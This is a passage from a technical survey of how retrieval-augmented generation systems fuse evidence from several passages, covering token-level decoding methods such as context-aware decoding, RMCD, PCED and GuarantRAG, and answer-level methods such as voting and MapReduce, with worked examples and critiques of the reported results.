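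The rule can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Suppose the passage gives 1937 as the opening year and 1932 as the start of construction, and the model already predicts 1937 without the passage. The logits for 1937 might be 6.0 with the passage and 5.5 without it, compared with 4.0 and −1.0 for 1932. With β = 1, the scores are 6.5 for 1937 and 9.0 for 1932. The system writes 1932 because the passage raised its logit by 5.0 and the logit for 1937 by only 0.5.

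*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) measured this side effect on six instruction-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points when passages contradicted the models' memory. On ordinary passages, it lost 2.1 points and made 7.1% of the models' correct answers wrong. Doubling its strength increased the loss to 7.7 points.

Part of the problem is that removing the passage also changes the instruction that refers to it. Lee and colleagues separated the two changes by comparing the full prompt with two altered versions:

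- One replaces "answer using the passage" with an instruction to ignore the passage.
- The other keeps the instruction but substitutes a passage from another question.

Changing the passage moved the models' predictions about 22 times as much as changing the instruction. But when the passage agreed with memory, the instruction's effect shrank by 59% and the passage's by only 31%. A system can therefore emphasise the instruction strongly with little harm to ordinary answers. Factorized contrastive decoding (FCD) does this by giving the instruction contrast a strength of 1.0 and the passage contrast 0.5. It gained 7.2 points on contradicting passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, but needs three runs of the model for every token.

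Plain context-aware decoding makes little difference on typical retrieval tasks. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared it with ordinary decoding in 30 settings, using two Qwen3.5 models and Phi-3-medium with five or ten documents, and the scores never differed by more than 0.8 points. The method treats all the retrieved text as one block and contrasts it with the model's memory, so it can't favour one passage over another.

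### RMCD: weights that can be negative

*Relevance-aware Multi-context Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-augmented Visual Question Answering* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents RMCD, a decoding method for questions about images, such as when the tower in a photograph was built. RMCD gives each passage its own weight. It runs the model once per passage and once with no passage, multiplies each run's logits by that run's weight and adds the results.

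To set the weights, softmax first turns the retriever's scores into relevance values *w* that add up to one. The system then compares each passage with the most relevant one, *w*₁:

$$\alpha_j = M - (M - m)\,\frac{w_1 - w_j}{w_1}$$

With the default limits of *M* = 4 and *m* = −1, the weight simplifies to 5*w*ⱼ/*w*₁ − 1. The most relevant passage gets a weight of 4, one that is a fifth as relevant gets 0, and anything less relevant gets a negative weight. The run without passages has a relevance of zero, so its weight is −1.

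In the bridge example, suppose the relevance values are 0.50 for Passage 2, 0.45 for Passage 1 and 0.05 for the distractor, which give weights of 4, 3.5 and −0.5. Because the distractor's weight is negative, a high logit it gives to the wrong length counts against that length. With only one passage, the weights are 4 and −1, and the most likely token is always the same as in context-aware decoding with β = 1/3.

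Subtraction can also make a meaningless token score too high. Suppose such a token has a logit of −2 with the passage and −20 without it, and the right answer has logits of 3 and 1. With weights of 4 and −1, the meaningless token scores 12 and the right answer 11. RMCD therefore first combines only the runs with the most relevant passages, and rules out any token less than a fifth as probable as the most probable one.

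This filter mattered more than the negative weights. Kim and colleagues tested both with BLIP-2, a vision-language model, on two sets of image questions:

| Version | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Full RMCD | 39.5 | 21.0 |
| No filter on unlikely tokens | 37.2 | 12.5 |
| No negative weights | 38.8 | 20.8 |
| No run without passages | 36.3 | 20.2 |
| Weights from rank only, ignoring scores | 35.4 | 20.2 |

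In the third and fourth rows, removing every negative weight does less damage than removing only the run without passages, even though the first change also removes that run. Taken at face value, this means subtracting weak passages helps only if the system also subtracts the model's memory.

The evidence on text alone is limited to one test, in which RMCD raised LLaMA-7B's exact match on Natural Questions from 24.1 to 26.6 with five passages.

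Kim and colleagues also added RMCD to two existing systems that answer questions about images and already ran the model once per passage. In one, the time per question rose from 0.45 to 0.47 seconds. In the other, it fell from 1.55 to 1.04 seconds because RMCD replaced a beam search.

### PCED: one passage chooses each token

Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding (PCED), the method of Corallo and Papotti, also runs one stream per passage and one without passages, but it doesn't add the streams together. It computes a score for each token in the stream of each passage *k*:

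$$\hat{s}_k(t) = (1+\beta)\, z_k(t) - \beta\, z_0(t) + \gamma \log r_k$$

The first two terms are context-aware decoding for a single passage, with *z*₀ as the logits of the stream without passages. The last term is a retrieval prior, which favours passages that the search system scores as relevant. The relevance *r*, between 0 and 1, is the harmonic mean of the retriever's and the reranker's scores, so it is low if either score is low.

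The logarithm of a number below one is negative, so the prior lowers the score of every token in that stream. With γ = 2.5, the penalty is 0.26 for a passage with a relevance of 0.9 and 5.76 for one with a relevance of 0.1. The system then selects the token with the highest score across all streams and appends it to each of them.

Suppose that, after the contrast, the distractor's stream gives the wrong length a score of 12 and Passage 2's stream gives 1,280 metres a score of 9. If the distractor's relevance is 0.1 and Passage 2's is 0.9, the final scores are 6.2 and 8.7, so the answer contains the right length. Because the rule takes a maximum, each token comes from one passage, but different tokens can come from different passages. In the bridge question, the year could come from Passage 1 and the length from Passage 2.

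Adding the same constant to all the logits in a run leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it can change the winner when a system compares the highest score in each run. Summing the runs, as RMCD does, avoids this because the constant shifts every token's score equally. The published maximum rule uses logits, so it relies on their being on a similar scale in every run. Converting them to log-probabilities first would remove the problem.

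Corallo and Papotti removed the contrast and the prior in turn, with 90 retrieved passages per question:

| Model and question set | Contrast only | Prior only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 46 | 53 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 52 | 70 | 85 |
| Mistral-Nemo, HotpotQA | 57 | 65 | 66 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Natural Questions | 71 | 80 | 81 |

The prior matters for both models. Adding the contrast to it gains 11 to 15 points for Llama but only one point for Mistral.

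Llama was also very sensitive to the contrast strength, β. On Natural Questions, fixing β at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 gave scores of 88, 65, 84 and 62. Each score comes from a single run, and the pattern is too irregular to suggest a best setting. PCED sets β automatically, based on how much the passage changes the prediction for the first token, and keeps that value for the rest of the answer.

With the prior in place, adding passages did little harm: HotpotQA scores stayed between 63 and 65 from 8 to 128 passages.

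Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding (DCCD), by Li and colleagues, also suggests that relevance matters, though its design is different. It starts with the logits from a prompt containing every document, adds those from the most promising document's run and subtracts those from the least promising one's. It ranks the documents by the model's answer when asked whether each one contains enough information for the question, and by how concentrated the next-token predictions are.

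On questions with conflicting documents, Qwen3.5-2B scored 16.7% with both signals and lost 6.3 points without the first. Dropping the second signal changed the score by less than half a point on all five question sets. A misleading document can make a model as confident as a correct one, so next-token confidence is a poor guide to which document to use.

PCED produces its first token in 0.14 seconds because it loads stored caches, not because of its scoring rule. Any method that keeps passages in separate streams could load the same caches.

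Storage is the main drawback. At about 122 kilobytes per token, caches for the 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues searched would need more than 250 terabytes. Corallo and Papotti recommend PCED for collections that change rarely and are used to answer many questions, such as a company's knowledge base.

### GuarantRAG: evidence in the hidden state

GuarantRAG, by Zhao and colleagues, combines two drafts instead of a stream for each passage. It works in five steps:

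1. A small model decides whether the question needs retrieval. If it doesn't, the main model answers directly.
2. The main model writes a draft from memory.
3. A specially trained copy of the model writes a second draft from the passages.
4. Another language model splits the second draft into segments that each contain one fact.
5. The main model writes the final answer. At each token, the system finds the segment most similar to the current sentence and adds that segment's vector to the model's hidden state.

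Zhao and colleagues trained the copy in step 3 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They used the content of the retrieved documents as the preferred text and the model's draft from memory as the rejected text, even when the draft was correct, because the training was meant to make the copy rely on the documents. Two further terms penalised evidence drafts that were longer than the memory draft or that strayed from the question.

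If *h* is the hidden state, *s*\* the chosen segment and γ a strength setting, the fifth step is:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \gamma\, h(s^*)$$

The model computes its logits by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix *W*, so we can rewrite the step as an addition of logits:

$$W\tilde{h} = Wh + \gamma\, W h(s^*)$$

The first term is the model's ordinary logits, and the second is a bonus for tokens that match the chosen fact. Unlike PCED's scores, the bonus doesn't depend on the exact words written so far and changes only when the system matches the sentence to another segment. It has to represent a whole fact, such as a name with its date, in one vector. The formula has no separate term for the memory draft, which can affect the final answer only indirectly.

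Zhao and colleagues measured how much the training and the fusion step each contributed. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-14B, ordinary RAG scored 34.5 on exact match. The score rose to 37.1 with only the fusion step added, 38.2 with only the trained evidence model, and 40.7 with both. More than half of the combined gain came from training the model to write a better evidence draft.

In a broader test that averaged five metrics over five question sets, removing the length penalty lowered the score by 7.4 points, compared with 5.3 for removing the fusion step and 3.7 for removing the DPO training. A short draft leaves fewer segments to choose from, which may make it easier to pick the right one.

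The GuarantRAG paper also tested other ways of merging the drafts with Qwen3-8B. Putting both drafts in a prompt and asking the model to combine them scored 67.6 on average over three question sets, compared with 71.0 for merging them with an attention mechanism and 71.7 for GuarantRAG's own method.

Small differences like the last one are hard to interpret. For GuarantRAG on Qwen3-14B in thinking mode with keyword search, the paper reports averages of 74.2, 75.2 and 76.7 in different places, apparently for the same set-up.

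Zhao and colleagues report that GuarantRAG took 4.23 seconds per question, compared with 3.18 for ordinary RAG, and used 16% more tokens. They count 167 answer tokens per question, against 156 for ordinary RAG. That seems too few to include two drafts and a final answer, even though the first step sends more than half of the questions straight to the main model, so the real overhead may be larger.

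### What the model has to expose

These methods need more from a model than its text. The table shows how many times each one runs the main model for every token of the final answer when the search returns ten passages:

| Method | Runs per token | Required access |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 2 | All logits |
| Grounded Decoding | 2 | All logits |
| FCD | 3 | All logits |
| RMCD | 11 | All logits |
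| PCED | 11 | All logits |
| DCCD | 11 | All logits |
| GuarantRAG | 1, after writing two drafts | Hidden state |

Running the model a second time roughly doubles the time per token. Shihab and colleagues measured 12.5 milliseconds for ordinary RAG, 24.1 for context-aware decoding and 25.0 for Grounded Decoding. DCCD can cut its runs from 11 to three by ranking the documents only once, before generation starts.

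Anyone who runs an open-weight model has full access to its logits and hidden states. Providers of closed models usually withhold them, though some return the probabilities of a few candidate tokens at each position.

A short list of candidates fails where contrast is most useful. If the passage gives 1937 but the model strongly favors 1936 from its training, 1937 may not appear among the top candidates in the run without the passage. The system then has only an upper bound on the probability of 1937, which is the probability of the last candidate on the list. Using that bound instead would understate the effect of the passage.

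Through an API, PCED would also need 550 requests to generate a 50-token answer from ten passages, and the API would have to let the client supply a partial answer for the model to continue.

GuarantRAG needs access to the hidden state, which is even harder to get from a closed model. For such models, Zhao and colleagues replace the vector with temporary instructions in the prompt, sample several candidate text fragments and use a small local model to pick the best one. Choosing among finished fragments is closer to answer-level fusion, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this method is slower and less accurate than changing the hidden state.

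## Whether token-level fusion makes long answers less coherent

A token-level method picks each word by its score at that step, so a different passage can determine each word. An answer can therefore change its source or line of argument mid-sentence. This is the usual reason for expecting token-level fusion to produce incoherent text, and Zhao and colleagues assert in their related-work paragraph that it does.

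Suppose someone asks why a bridge opened late. Passage 1 blames a shortage of steel and Passage 2 blames a lawsuit. The system averages the two runs with equal weights, and has so far written "The opening was delayed because the steel". The probabilities for the next word might be:

| Next word | With Passage 1 | With Passage 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortage | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.275 |
| supplier | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.350 |

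The system writes "supplier", and the run with Passage 2 may then favour "sued". The sentence is grammatical and each word is likely given the words before it, but neither passage supports the claim.

Two features of token-level fusion limit the loss of coherence. Each run receives the whole answer so far, including words that came from other passages, so all the runs continue the same sentence. And if every run gives the same token the highest probability, the average does too, so the answer can switch from one passage to another only where the runs disagree.

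Short-answer scores can't test whether token-level fusion makes long answers less coherent, because a one-word answer is too short to change direction. The question-answering results for REPLUG, BERAG, RMCD and PCED in the previous sections come from short answers, lists or multiple-choice exams. Xu and colleagues tested Tok-RAG on longer outputs, including ELI5, a set of questions that ask for simple explanations. Its ELI5 score rose from 15.2 to 17.6 on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, but an answer that contradicts itself can still share many words with the reference.

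Merging predictions at every token can badly damage long outputs when the predictions come from different models. *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025) merged two models this way. On short multiple-choice answers, the pair did about as well as either model alone. On mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, it scored 59.6%, against 72.4% and 74.8% for the separate models. The main cause was that the models split words differently. If one writes "So" as the start of "Sofia", a model that treats "Sofia" as a single token has to continue from a fragment it rarely sees, and its next prediction may be garbage. One model reading several passages always splits words the same way, so this result is weak evidence about RAG.

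### kNN-LM and open-ended text

The best-known test of token-level fusion on longer text is *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023). It evaluates kNN-LM, which mixes a model's predictions with words that followed similar contexts in a stored text collection, and TRIME, a variant trained with retrieval. Each model received the first 100 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts and wrote the next 150, with and without the stored collection.

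The evaluation used four automatic measures. MAUVE compares a large set of generated texts with a set of human-written ones. RankGen scores how well a continuation fits its opening, and GPT-3 perplexity measures how predictable the text is to a larger model. The fourth measures the overlap between the names in the generated text and those in the real continuation.

| Measure | Better if | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with kNN-LM | TRIME without store | TRIME with store |
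|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | higher | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| RankGen | higher | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-3 perplexity | lower | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| Name overlap | higher | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

None of these scores measures coherence alone. MAUVE comes close in one respect. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's kind of comparison is sensitive to disrupted syntax and coherence but misses several surface changes.

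Three English teachers and editors also compared 45 pairs of continuations for grammar, fluency, consistency and logic. They preferred plain GPT-2 in 51% of judgements and kNN-LM in 49%. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, so the test could have missed a modest difference. Both models made serious errors. One kNN-LM continuation described a northbound road as curving both northeast and northwest, and one GPT-2 continuation had a person born in 1584 still alive in 1742.

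The store lowered GPT-2's perplexity on existing text from 14.8 to 12.6 but did not improve the text GPT-2 wrote. The perplexity gain came from a minority of tokens. The researchers found that kNN-LM raised the probability of the correct token in 42% of cases and lowered it in 58%. For example, with the store's weight at 0.25, a rare name that the model gives 0.02 and the store gives 0.80 rises to 0.215, while an ordinary word that the model gives 0.50 and the store never proposes falls to 0.375. The large gains on rare words outweigh the smaller losses in the perplexity score, but a model writing 150 tokens also has to get the ordinary words right.

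The store also became less useful as the generated text got longer. Its predictions spread over more candidates, and they did so faster than the model's own predictions. This was probably because the system was searching with its own text, which became less and less like the stored human text.

This is good evidence that better next-word prediction need not mean better writing. It is weak evidence about coherence in RAG, because GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and often produced incoherent text even without retrieval. Later work suggests that kNN-LM has trouble with argument as well as style. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that it struggles with tasks that require combining several pieces of information, even with perfect retrieval.

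### Choosing whole phrases

If changing sources mid-sentence makes long answers less coherent, one remedy is to choose text in units larger than a token. A 50-token answer built one token at a time has 49 places where the source can change, but one built from five-token phrases has nine.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval is Accurate Generation*, built such a system on GPT-2. They collected 137 million phrases from Wikipedia, mostly grammatical units such as "a powerful message", and computed a vector for each from the surrounding text. At each step, the model compares the vector of the text so far with the phrase vectors and with those of ordinary tokens, then adds a phrase or a single token, so it can still write words that don't come from any document.

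They had each method continue 128-token openings from MiniPile, a mixed collection of text. Lower is better for the automatic coherence score here:

| Method | MAUVE | Coherence | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 42.6 | 3.56 | 78.7 |
| kNN-LM | 13.1 | 5.63 | 88.1 |
| CoG, an earlier phrase-copying system | 52.3 | 2.08 | 55.0 |
| Cao and colleagues | 81.6 | 3.25 | 76.3 |

In this test, kNN-LM was clearly less coherent than the model it was built on. This supports the complaint more strongly than the 2023 study does, though the texts differed. CoG has the best coherence score, but that is because it often repeats similar, meaningless sentences, as its low diversity shows. GPT-2 scored 69.7 on MAUVE before fine-tuning and 42.6 after, so the size of any gain depends on which version is the baseline.

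People rated 100 continuations on a four-point scale, and the phrase system scored 2.70 for coherence against 2.37 for fine-tuned GPT-2. The raters did not see kNN-LM's output, so their scores can be used to compare phrase retrieval with no retrieval, but not with token retrieval.

Larger units weren't enough by themselves, either. Cao and colleagues first trained the model on phrase boundaries from a grammar parser, then let it revise its own choices over two rounds. Without the revision, MAUVE was 7.9 and the coherence score was 4.14, both worse than fine-tuned GPT-2. *Flow of Spans* (2026) makes a related criticism, that methods in this family are biased towards particular ways of cutting text into pieces. A phrase can also read smoothly and still follow badly from the previous one, as when "opened in 1936" from one passage precedes "after the 1937 ceremony" from another.

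### Long answers from retrieved documents

*CoCoLex* (Santosh, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2025) compares decoding methods on five legal tasks in a setup closer to ordinary RAG, with all the retrieved passages in one prompt. One method, context-aware decoding, subtracts the predictions of a run without the passages. The paper's own method, also called CoCoLex, works like kNN-LM with the retrieved passages as its store, so it favours copying from them.

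The weight on the model's own prediction depends on the entropy *H* of that prediction, a measure of how spread out it is, and on the vocabulary size *V*:

$$\lambda = e^{-H/\log V}$$

If the model is split evenly between two words and has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, λ is 0.94 and copying gets a weight of 6%. That is a light touch, though it can settle a tie. (CoCoLex also smooths the weight over recent tokens.)

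An automatic evaluator, UniEval, scored whether the sentences formed a connected whole. These are the scores for Mistral-7B, where higher is better:

| Task | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | CoCoLex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 62.9 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Australian law questions | 84.6 | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| Financial regulation questions | 70.2 | 63.1 | 74.7 |
| European human rights questions | 80.0 | 69.4 | 86.4 |
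| US case analysis | 78.4 | 73.1 | 90.6 |

Context-aware decoding also lowered the coherence of Saul-7B, a legal model, on all five tasks, by 0.1 to 16.1 points, while CoCoLex raised it on four. Both methods change the prediction at every token, so the drop probably comes from the subtraction in context-aware decoding, which can raise the probability of words that continue the text poorly. Copying from well-written legal text may also inflate CoCoLex's automatic coherence scores.

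A legal expert then rated answers to 25 of the human rights questions on a five-point scale. Ordinary decoding averaged 4.88 for coherence, an adaptive version of context-aware decoding 4.84, and CoCoLex 4.92. Over 25 answers, a difference of 0.04 is one point on one answer. The automatic evaluator had scored the adaptive version 11 points below ordinary decoding on the same set of questions, so a reader may barely notice a large gap in automatic scores. The expert's ratings differed more on faithfulness, where ordinary decoding averaged 4.24 and the adaptive version 3.84.

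### The weight sweep in the GuarantRAG paper

Zhao and colleagues also ran an experiment that looks like a direct test of coherence. They took 500 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, retrieved five documents for each, and had GPT-4o answer from a mixture of two predictions, one without the documents *D* and one with them:

$$P(y \mid q) = (1-\lambda)\,P_\theta(y \mid q) + \lambda\,P_\phi(y \mid q, D)$$

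| Weight λ on retrieved evidence | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 67.1% | 73.2% | 76.8% | 79.4% | 81.5% |
| Coherence | 92.3% | 84.7% | 78.5% | 72.8% | 66.3% |
| Answers with an integration failure | 71.4% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

Coherence falls by 26 points as accuracy rises by 14. But coherence is lowest at λ = 1.0, where the first term disappears and GPT-4o answers from the documents without any mixing, as in ordinary RAG. If mixing were the cause, we would expect the lowest coherence at intermediate values of λ.

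Coherence also falls almost linearly, staying within 1.1 points of a straight line from 92.3 to 66.3. Answering a share λ of the questions from the documents and the rest from memory would produce about the same scores without mixing the two within any answer. The sweep therefore shows that relying on retrieved text lowers coherence, but not that combining tokens does.

It's also unclear whether the experiment mixed whole answers or individual tokens. The formula is defined over a whole answer *y*, so sampling from the mixture means picking one of two complete answers. Mixing token by token needs full next-token distributions, which OpenAI's interface does not return for GPT-4o, and the paper does not explain how the experiment got around this.

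The scores also have problems. A fact-checking model compared the claims in each answer with the retrieved documents. This measures faithfulness to the documents more than truth, and the score would tend to rise with λ whatever the documents contained. Three PhD students also rated 100 answers for accuracy, with substantial agreement. For coherence, GPT-4 rated the flow between sentences, people rated the language, and the researchers checked for contradictions. The paper does not explain how these ratings were combined into one percentage.

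At λ = 1.0, 67.3% of answers left out a key fact, contradicted the documents, blended facts wrongly or favoured less relevant material. Wrongly blended facts made up 19.1% of these failures, or about 13% of all answers. GPT-4o's prompt contained all five documents at that setting, so context-level fusion doesn't prevent the kind of error in the steel supplier example.

### Structure scores and segments

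The paper's main experiments include a separate human rating of structure. Three evaluators scored each answer from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (excellent flow), with 4 meaning well organised:

| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary RAG | GuarantRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 4.15 | 4.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.76 | 4.19 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking mode | 4.79 | 4.21 | 4.74 |

On these figures, joining the passages in a prompt lowers the score by more than half a point, while a method that its developers call token-level barely lowers it. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary RAG answer about an earthquake puts the fall in GDP growth in brackets in the middle of a general remark about economic disruption. GuarantRAG, which steers the model towards one extracted fact at a time, puts the same figures into complete sentences.

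Part of GuarantRAG's advantage comes from skipping retrieval, which its first step does for 57% of questions in thinking mode. If those answers scored 4.79, the same as the model without retrieval, the other 43% must have averaged about 4.67 to give the overall 4.74. That is still well above 4.21, provided the raters saw the same mix of questions.

The structure ratings are so regular that they call for caution. Compared with no retrieval, ordinary RAG scores 0.57, 0.57 and 0.58 lower in the three rows, and GuarantRAG scores 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05 lower. Human ratings of different models' answers would normally vary more. The paper also reports no agreement figure for these ratings and contains inconsistent averages elsewhere.

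GuarantRAG's segments are a similar remedy to Cao and colleagues' phrases, but longer. They average 43 tokens, each is meant to hold one fact, and they guide the wording without being copied. Zhao and colleagues compared tokens, sentences and segments as the unit on 500 question-answer pairs, but they measured how evenly the model's attention spread over the evidence, not how well the answers read. They also write that merging the drafts with an attention mechanism led to inconsistent choices from one token to the next, though for that comparison they report only average answer scores.

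A further check addressed the concern that adding facts to a bad draft would make the answer disjointed. Human raters found the structure of the drafts the model wrote from memory valid in 89.4% of 300 HotpotQA cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 93.2%. Both judged the drafts before any evidence was added, so the figures describe only the model's unaided writing.

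## Answer-level fusion: one answer per passage, then a merge

Token-level fusion can switch sources in the middle of a sentence. Answer-level fusion avoids this in its first stage, because the model finishes each partial answer before the system compares it with any other. The system then either selects one of these answers or has a model write a new one from all of them. Both stages use ordinary text, so the approach works with almost any model, including closed ones that return no token probabilities.

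### Selecting one answer

In majority voting, the model answers from each passage separately. The system groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "1,280 metres" and "1.28 km", and returns the answer with the largest group. A vote can be right more often than the answer from any single passage. Suppose each of five passages leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. At least three of the five answers will then be right 68% of the time, so the vote will be right at least that often, even if all the wrong answers agree. But five copies of one news story share their errors, so a vote among them is no more accurate than the answer from one copy.

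Confidence selection keeps the answer the model gave the highest probability. Because that probability is a product over tokens, it tends to be lower for long answers. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.60 beats a four-token answer whose tokens each have 0.85, because 0.85 to the fourth power is 0.52. Averaging the log-probability per token removes this bias. RAG-Sequence also scores complete answers, but it adds up each answer's scores across passages, while confidence selection uses only the highest score.

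A third rule is simply to take the first answer that isn't empty. Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal (2026), in *ChunkRank*, compared it with other selection rules on long documents, which they split into chunks of up to 6,000 tokens. They used 500 questions from each of two sets. A small model read each chunk and either copied out an answer or returned nothing. These are some of the exact-match scores:

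| Selection rule | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| First non-empty answer | 22.4 | 45.4 |
| Highest model confidence | 20.8 | 47.4 |
| Answer most similar to the question | 18.8 | 45.2 |
| Random non-empty answer | 18.8 | 43.8 |
| Best answer, chosen with hindsight | 25.6 | 56.2 |

No rule reliably beat taking the first non-empty answer. By returning nothing for more than half of the chunks, the small model had already removed most of the wrong candidates. Judging by the hindsight row, a better rule could gain at most 3 points on Natural Questions and 11 on TriviaQA. On most of the remaining questions, no chunk had produced the right answer.

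With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader and 100 questions per set, taking the first non-empty answer scored 36.0 on Natural Questions, and taking the answer most similar to the question scored 24.0. Nautiyal and colleagues didn't test voting, which would help little in their setting because usually only one chunk of a document contains the answer. Passages from a search system repeat each other more often, so there are more matching answers to count.

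### Writing a new answer from the partial ones

Selection returns one partial answer unchanged. In the bridge example, Passage 1 might produce "1936" with high confidence and Passage 2 "1937, 1,280 metres" with less. Confidence selection then returns "1936" and loses the length, even though Passage 1 gives no conflicting length. Synthesis avoids this by giving all the partial answers to a model that writes a new answer from them.

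The usual scheme is MapReduce, which takes its name from a method for processing large data sets on many computers. It has three steps:

1. In the map step, the model reads each chunk *x* with the question *Q* and writes a short note.
2. If the notes are too long for one prompt, the model compresses groups of them, repeating this collapse step until they fit.
3. In the reduce step, the model reads the remaining notes and writes the final answer.

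The reduce step is context-level fusion on a smaller scale, with notes in place of passages. It has the same strengths, and numerous or misleading notes can overload the model in the same way.

### What coarse granularity means

Zhao and colleagues' complaint that answer-level fusion works at a coarse granularity covers two separate problems. One is that selection can't mix parts of different answers, which synthesis solves. The other is a loss that happens earlier, and synthesis doesn't prevent it. If *g* is the model that writes the notes and *h* the one that merges them, the final answer is:

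$$y = h\big(Q,\; g(Q, x_1),\; \dots,\; g(Q, x_n)\big)$$

The merger *h* receives only the notes, so it can't use a fact that was left out of them because it looked irrelevant in its own passage and mattered only in combination with another. For example, if the question is where a bridge's designer was born, one passage may name the designer while another, a biography, gives the birthplace without mentioning the bridge. The model may well note that the biography doesn't help, and no merger can then recover the birthplace.

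Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* The task is to find the second-smallest number in a long list. One worker (a model that reads one chunk) receives 3, 9 and 14, and another receives 5, 11 and 12. The correct answer is 5, but if each worker follows the original instruction, they return 9 and 11, and the answer is lost. In their system, a planner, another language model, rewrites the instruction so that each worker returns its *two* smallest numbers. The merger then has 3, 9, 5 and 11, and picks 5.

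The same method finds the *k*-th smallest number if each worker returns its *k* smallest. Any number a worker leaves out has at least *k* smaller numbers in its own chunk, so it can't be the answer. But the notes grow with *k*. Finding the median in a single round may require workers to return their entire chunks, and the merger then has to read the whole list.

So a system loses less when a short note can hold everything that the other passages might make relevant. For the designer question, a planner could ask workers to report the birthplace of any person they read about, but this works only if the planner anticipates the link.

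Nautiyal and colleagues measured how much splitting hurts on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions by dividing texts of about 1,300 tokens into 256-token pieces. Selecting the first non-empty answer scored 34.6 on 136 questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 55.1 when it read the whole text in one prompt. The two approaches tied on single-passage questions. The multi-hop gap overstates how much splitting hurts in practice, because texts that short don't need splitting and selection can't combine facts.

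### Notes with four fields

*LLM×MapReduce* tries to reduce the loss by prescribing what the notes contain. For each chunk, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, have the model fill in four fields:

- the facts in the chunk that bear on the question
- the reasoning that leads from these facts to an answer
- the answer itself, or "no information", in which case later steps ignore the chunk
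- a confidence score out of 5

The merger can combine facts and reasoning from different chunks when no chunk has the whole answer. The confidence score helps it choose when two chunks disagree, but separate runs may use the scale differently, so the prompt includes scored examples to align them. For a text stating that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete, "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete" gets 3.5 and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0. Zhou and colleagues call this calibration, though it only shows the model how to apply the scale and doesn't check the scores against how often the answers are right.

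They tested the method on InfiniteBench, a set of tasks with inputs averaging more than 100,000 tokens, using Llama-3-70B with its 8,000-token window. They then removed the scored examples, and after that the structured notes as well:

| Version | Lookup | English texts | Code | Finding numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.6 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 91.4 |
| Without scored examples | 96.0 | 39.2 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
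| Without scored examples or structured notes | 97.1 | 25.9 | 46.5 | 56.0 |

The notes matter far more than the calibration. They make the most difference for finding numbers, where the merger has to compare results from different chunks, and hardly any for lookups, where the merger needs only the bare answer. This fits the account of granularity above.

LongAgent, an earlier system, passes only answers to a leader model, which groups them and picks a random representative from each group. With the same Llama model, LongAgent averaged 53.8 across nine tasks and *LLM×MapReduce* averaged 68.7. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to evidence that the random choice discards.

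### Three sources of loss

Xu and colleagues separate the ways a split-and-merge system can fail. They measure its score as a fraction of the ideal score and write that fraction as a product:

$$\rho_{\text{system}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{aggregator}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The task factor is the score an ideal merger would reach with perfect notes in the prescribed format. The aggregator factor compares the actual merger with the ideal one on perfect notes. The model factor covers the workers' mistakes in their notes. If the factors are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80, their product is about 0.68, so the system keeps 68% of the ideal score. Taking the negative logarithm of each factor turns the product into a sum of losses, 0.11 + 0.05 + 0.22 = 0.38.

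The equation holds by definition because the intermediate scores cancel, but it is useful for diagnosis. When the task is to find the second-smallest number, asking each worker for only one number creates a large task loss. Asking for two removes that loss, which a better model would not have done. Nobody can observe perfect notes or an ideal merger, so Xu and colleagues infer the terms by varying the chunk size and the merger's prompt.

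The decomposition can also be used to argue that splitting gives a lower loss on long enough texts. Suppose a single strong model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the text's length, *T*, while a split system loses at most a fixed amount per chunk, including any loss from merging. The split system's loss then grows at most in proportion to *T*, so beyond some length it is smaller than the single model's, even if the workers are weaker models.

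In an invented example, with *T* in thousands of tokens, the single model's loss is 0.0001*T*² and the split system's is 0.01*T*. The losses are equal at 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, the single model's loss is 4 and the split system's is 2, so the split system does better. But a loss of 2 means that it keeps only 14% of the ideal score, compared with 2% for the single model. The split system can therefore be better at great lengths and still perform poorly.

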